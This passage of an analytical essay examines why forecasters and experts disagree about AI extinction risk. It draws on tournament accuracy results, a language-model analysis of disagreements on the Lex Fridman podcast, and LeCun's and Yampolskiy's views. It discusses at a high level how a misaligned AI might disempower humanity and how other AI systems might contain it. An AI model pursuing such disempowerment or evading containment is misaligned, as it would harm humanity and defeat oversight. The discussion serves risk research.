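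People don't have to wait for a formal answer before they change their estimates. Suppose the events of 2026 convinced both groups that there is now a 50% chance of a "yes". Using the medians in the table above, the sceptics' estimate would be:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%

The concerned group's estimate would be about 24%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would fall from more than 200 to about 43, almost entirely because the sceptics had become more worried, but the difference in percentage points would barely change. The study's 5% figure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely people thought each was in 2023, so it doesn't show how much a surprising answer could change the estimates. If the concerned group's probabilities are right, the median sceptic will learn about 120 times as much from this question as the sceptics expect to.

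Participants considered one event at a time, so the study can't show how the sceptics would react to several surprises together. Two surprises with a common cause, such as a more capable model, would shift their estimates less than two independent ones. People also don't always react as they predicted. Some concerned participants lowered their estimates because of policy changes that they had expected to matter little.

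### What near-term accuracy can settle

We could ask which group has predicted events better so far, instead of which events would change people's minds. The 2022 tournament allows this comparison because it included short-range questions as well as questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. They cover AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

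The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on questions resolved by mid-2025. These results therefore don't support trusting the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction on the grounds that they predict better than experts, nor do they show that experts' knowledge of the subject gave them a general advantage.

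The two groups were equally accurate, but they made different predictions about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off. This is only one question, and it is more relevant to when powerful AI will arrive than to what a misaligned one would do.

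The results are even less useful for the conditional estimate. None of the topics tests how well institutions would contain a misaligned AI, or how hard it would be for one to disempower humanity. Someone could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still misjudge either by a factor of 100. Rosenberg and colleagues ask what we should conclude if one side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030, but leave open how much that should support its estimate for 2100.

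### Disagreements about causes and forecasts

How much evidence could help also depends on the kind of disagreement. Data can settle disagreements about present facts, and time can settle disagreements about forecasts, but neither will settle a conflict of values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to sort the disagreements in a large body of public argument.

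The study used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, whose guests included many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value or a definition, and added premises that a guest had apparently assumed but left unstated.

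On existential risk, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of them. The models then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all their others. The table gives the average composition of the 7,477 pairs in which the models found at least one specific disagreement.

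| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Forecasts, by contrast, made up more than twice their expected share of the disagreements. This fits the 2023 study, in which the groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen next. The low share for values isn't just a result of the method missing them, because the same method traced about a third of disagreements about AI companions to values.

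The percentages are less reliable than they would be with 7,526 independent pairs, because the pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each used many times. After accounting for this reuse, the share of disagreements that are causal exceeds the share of premises that are causal by between 6 and 17 percentage points. All the arguments come from one podcast, whose guests often discuss technical questions and may leave their values unstated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. The reasons guests give in an interview may also differ from the ones that convinced them.

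One pair in the study illustrates a root disagreement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants that block attacks by other AIs, as spam filters block unwanted email, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He says control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

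Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to failures that nobody can recover from

Four further disagreements between them follow from the question about gradual improvement.

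Assuming misalignment would not bring LeCun and Yampolskiy much closer, because all three questions remain open after a misaligned AI has been deployed. The easiest to test in advance is whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a misaligned one. Researchers could put a misaligned system in a simulated network with several well-behaved ones and measure how often they contain it. LeCun would have to explain repeated failures, but Yampolskiy could accept repeated successes and still say that they show nothing about far more capable systems.
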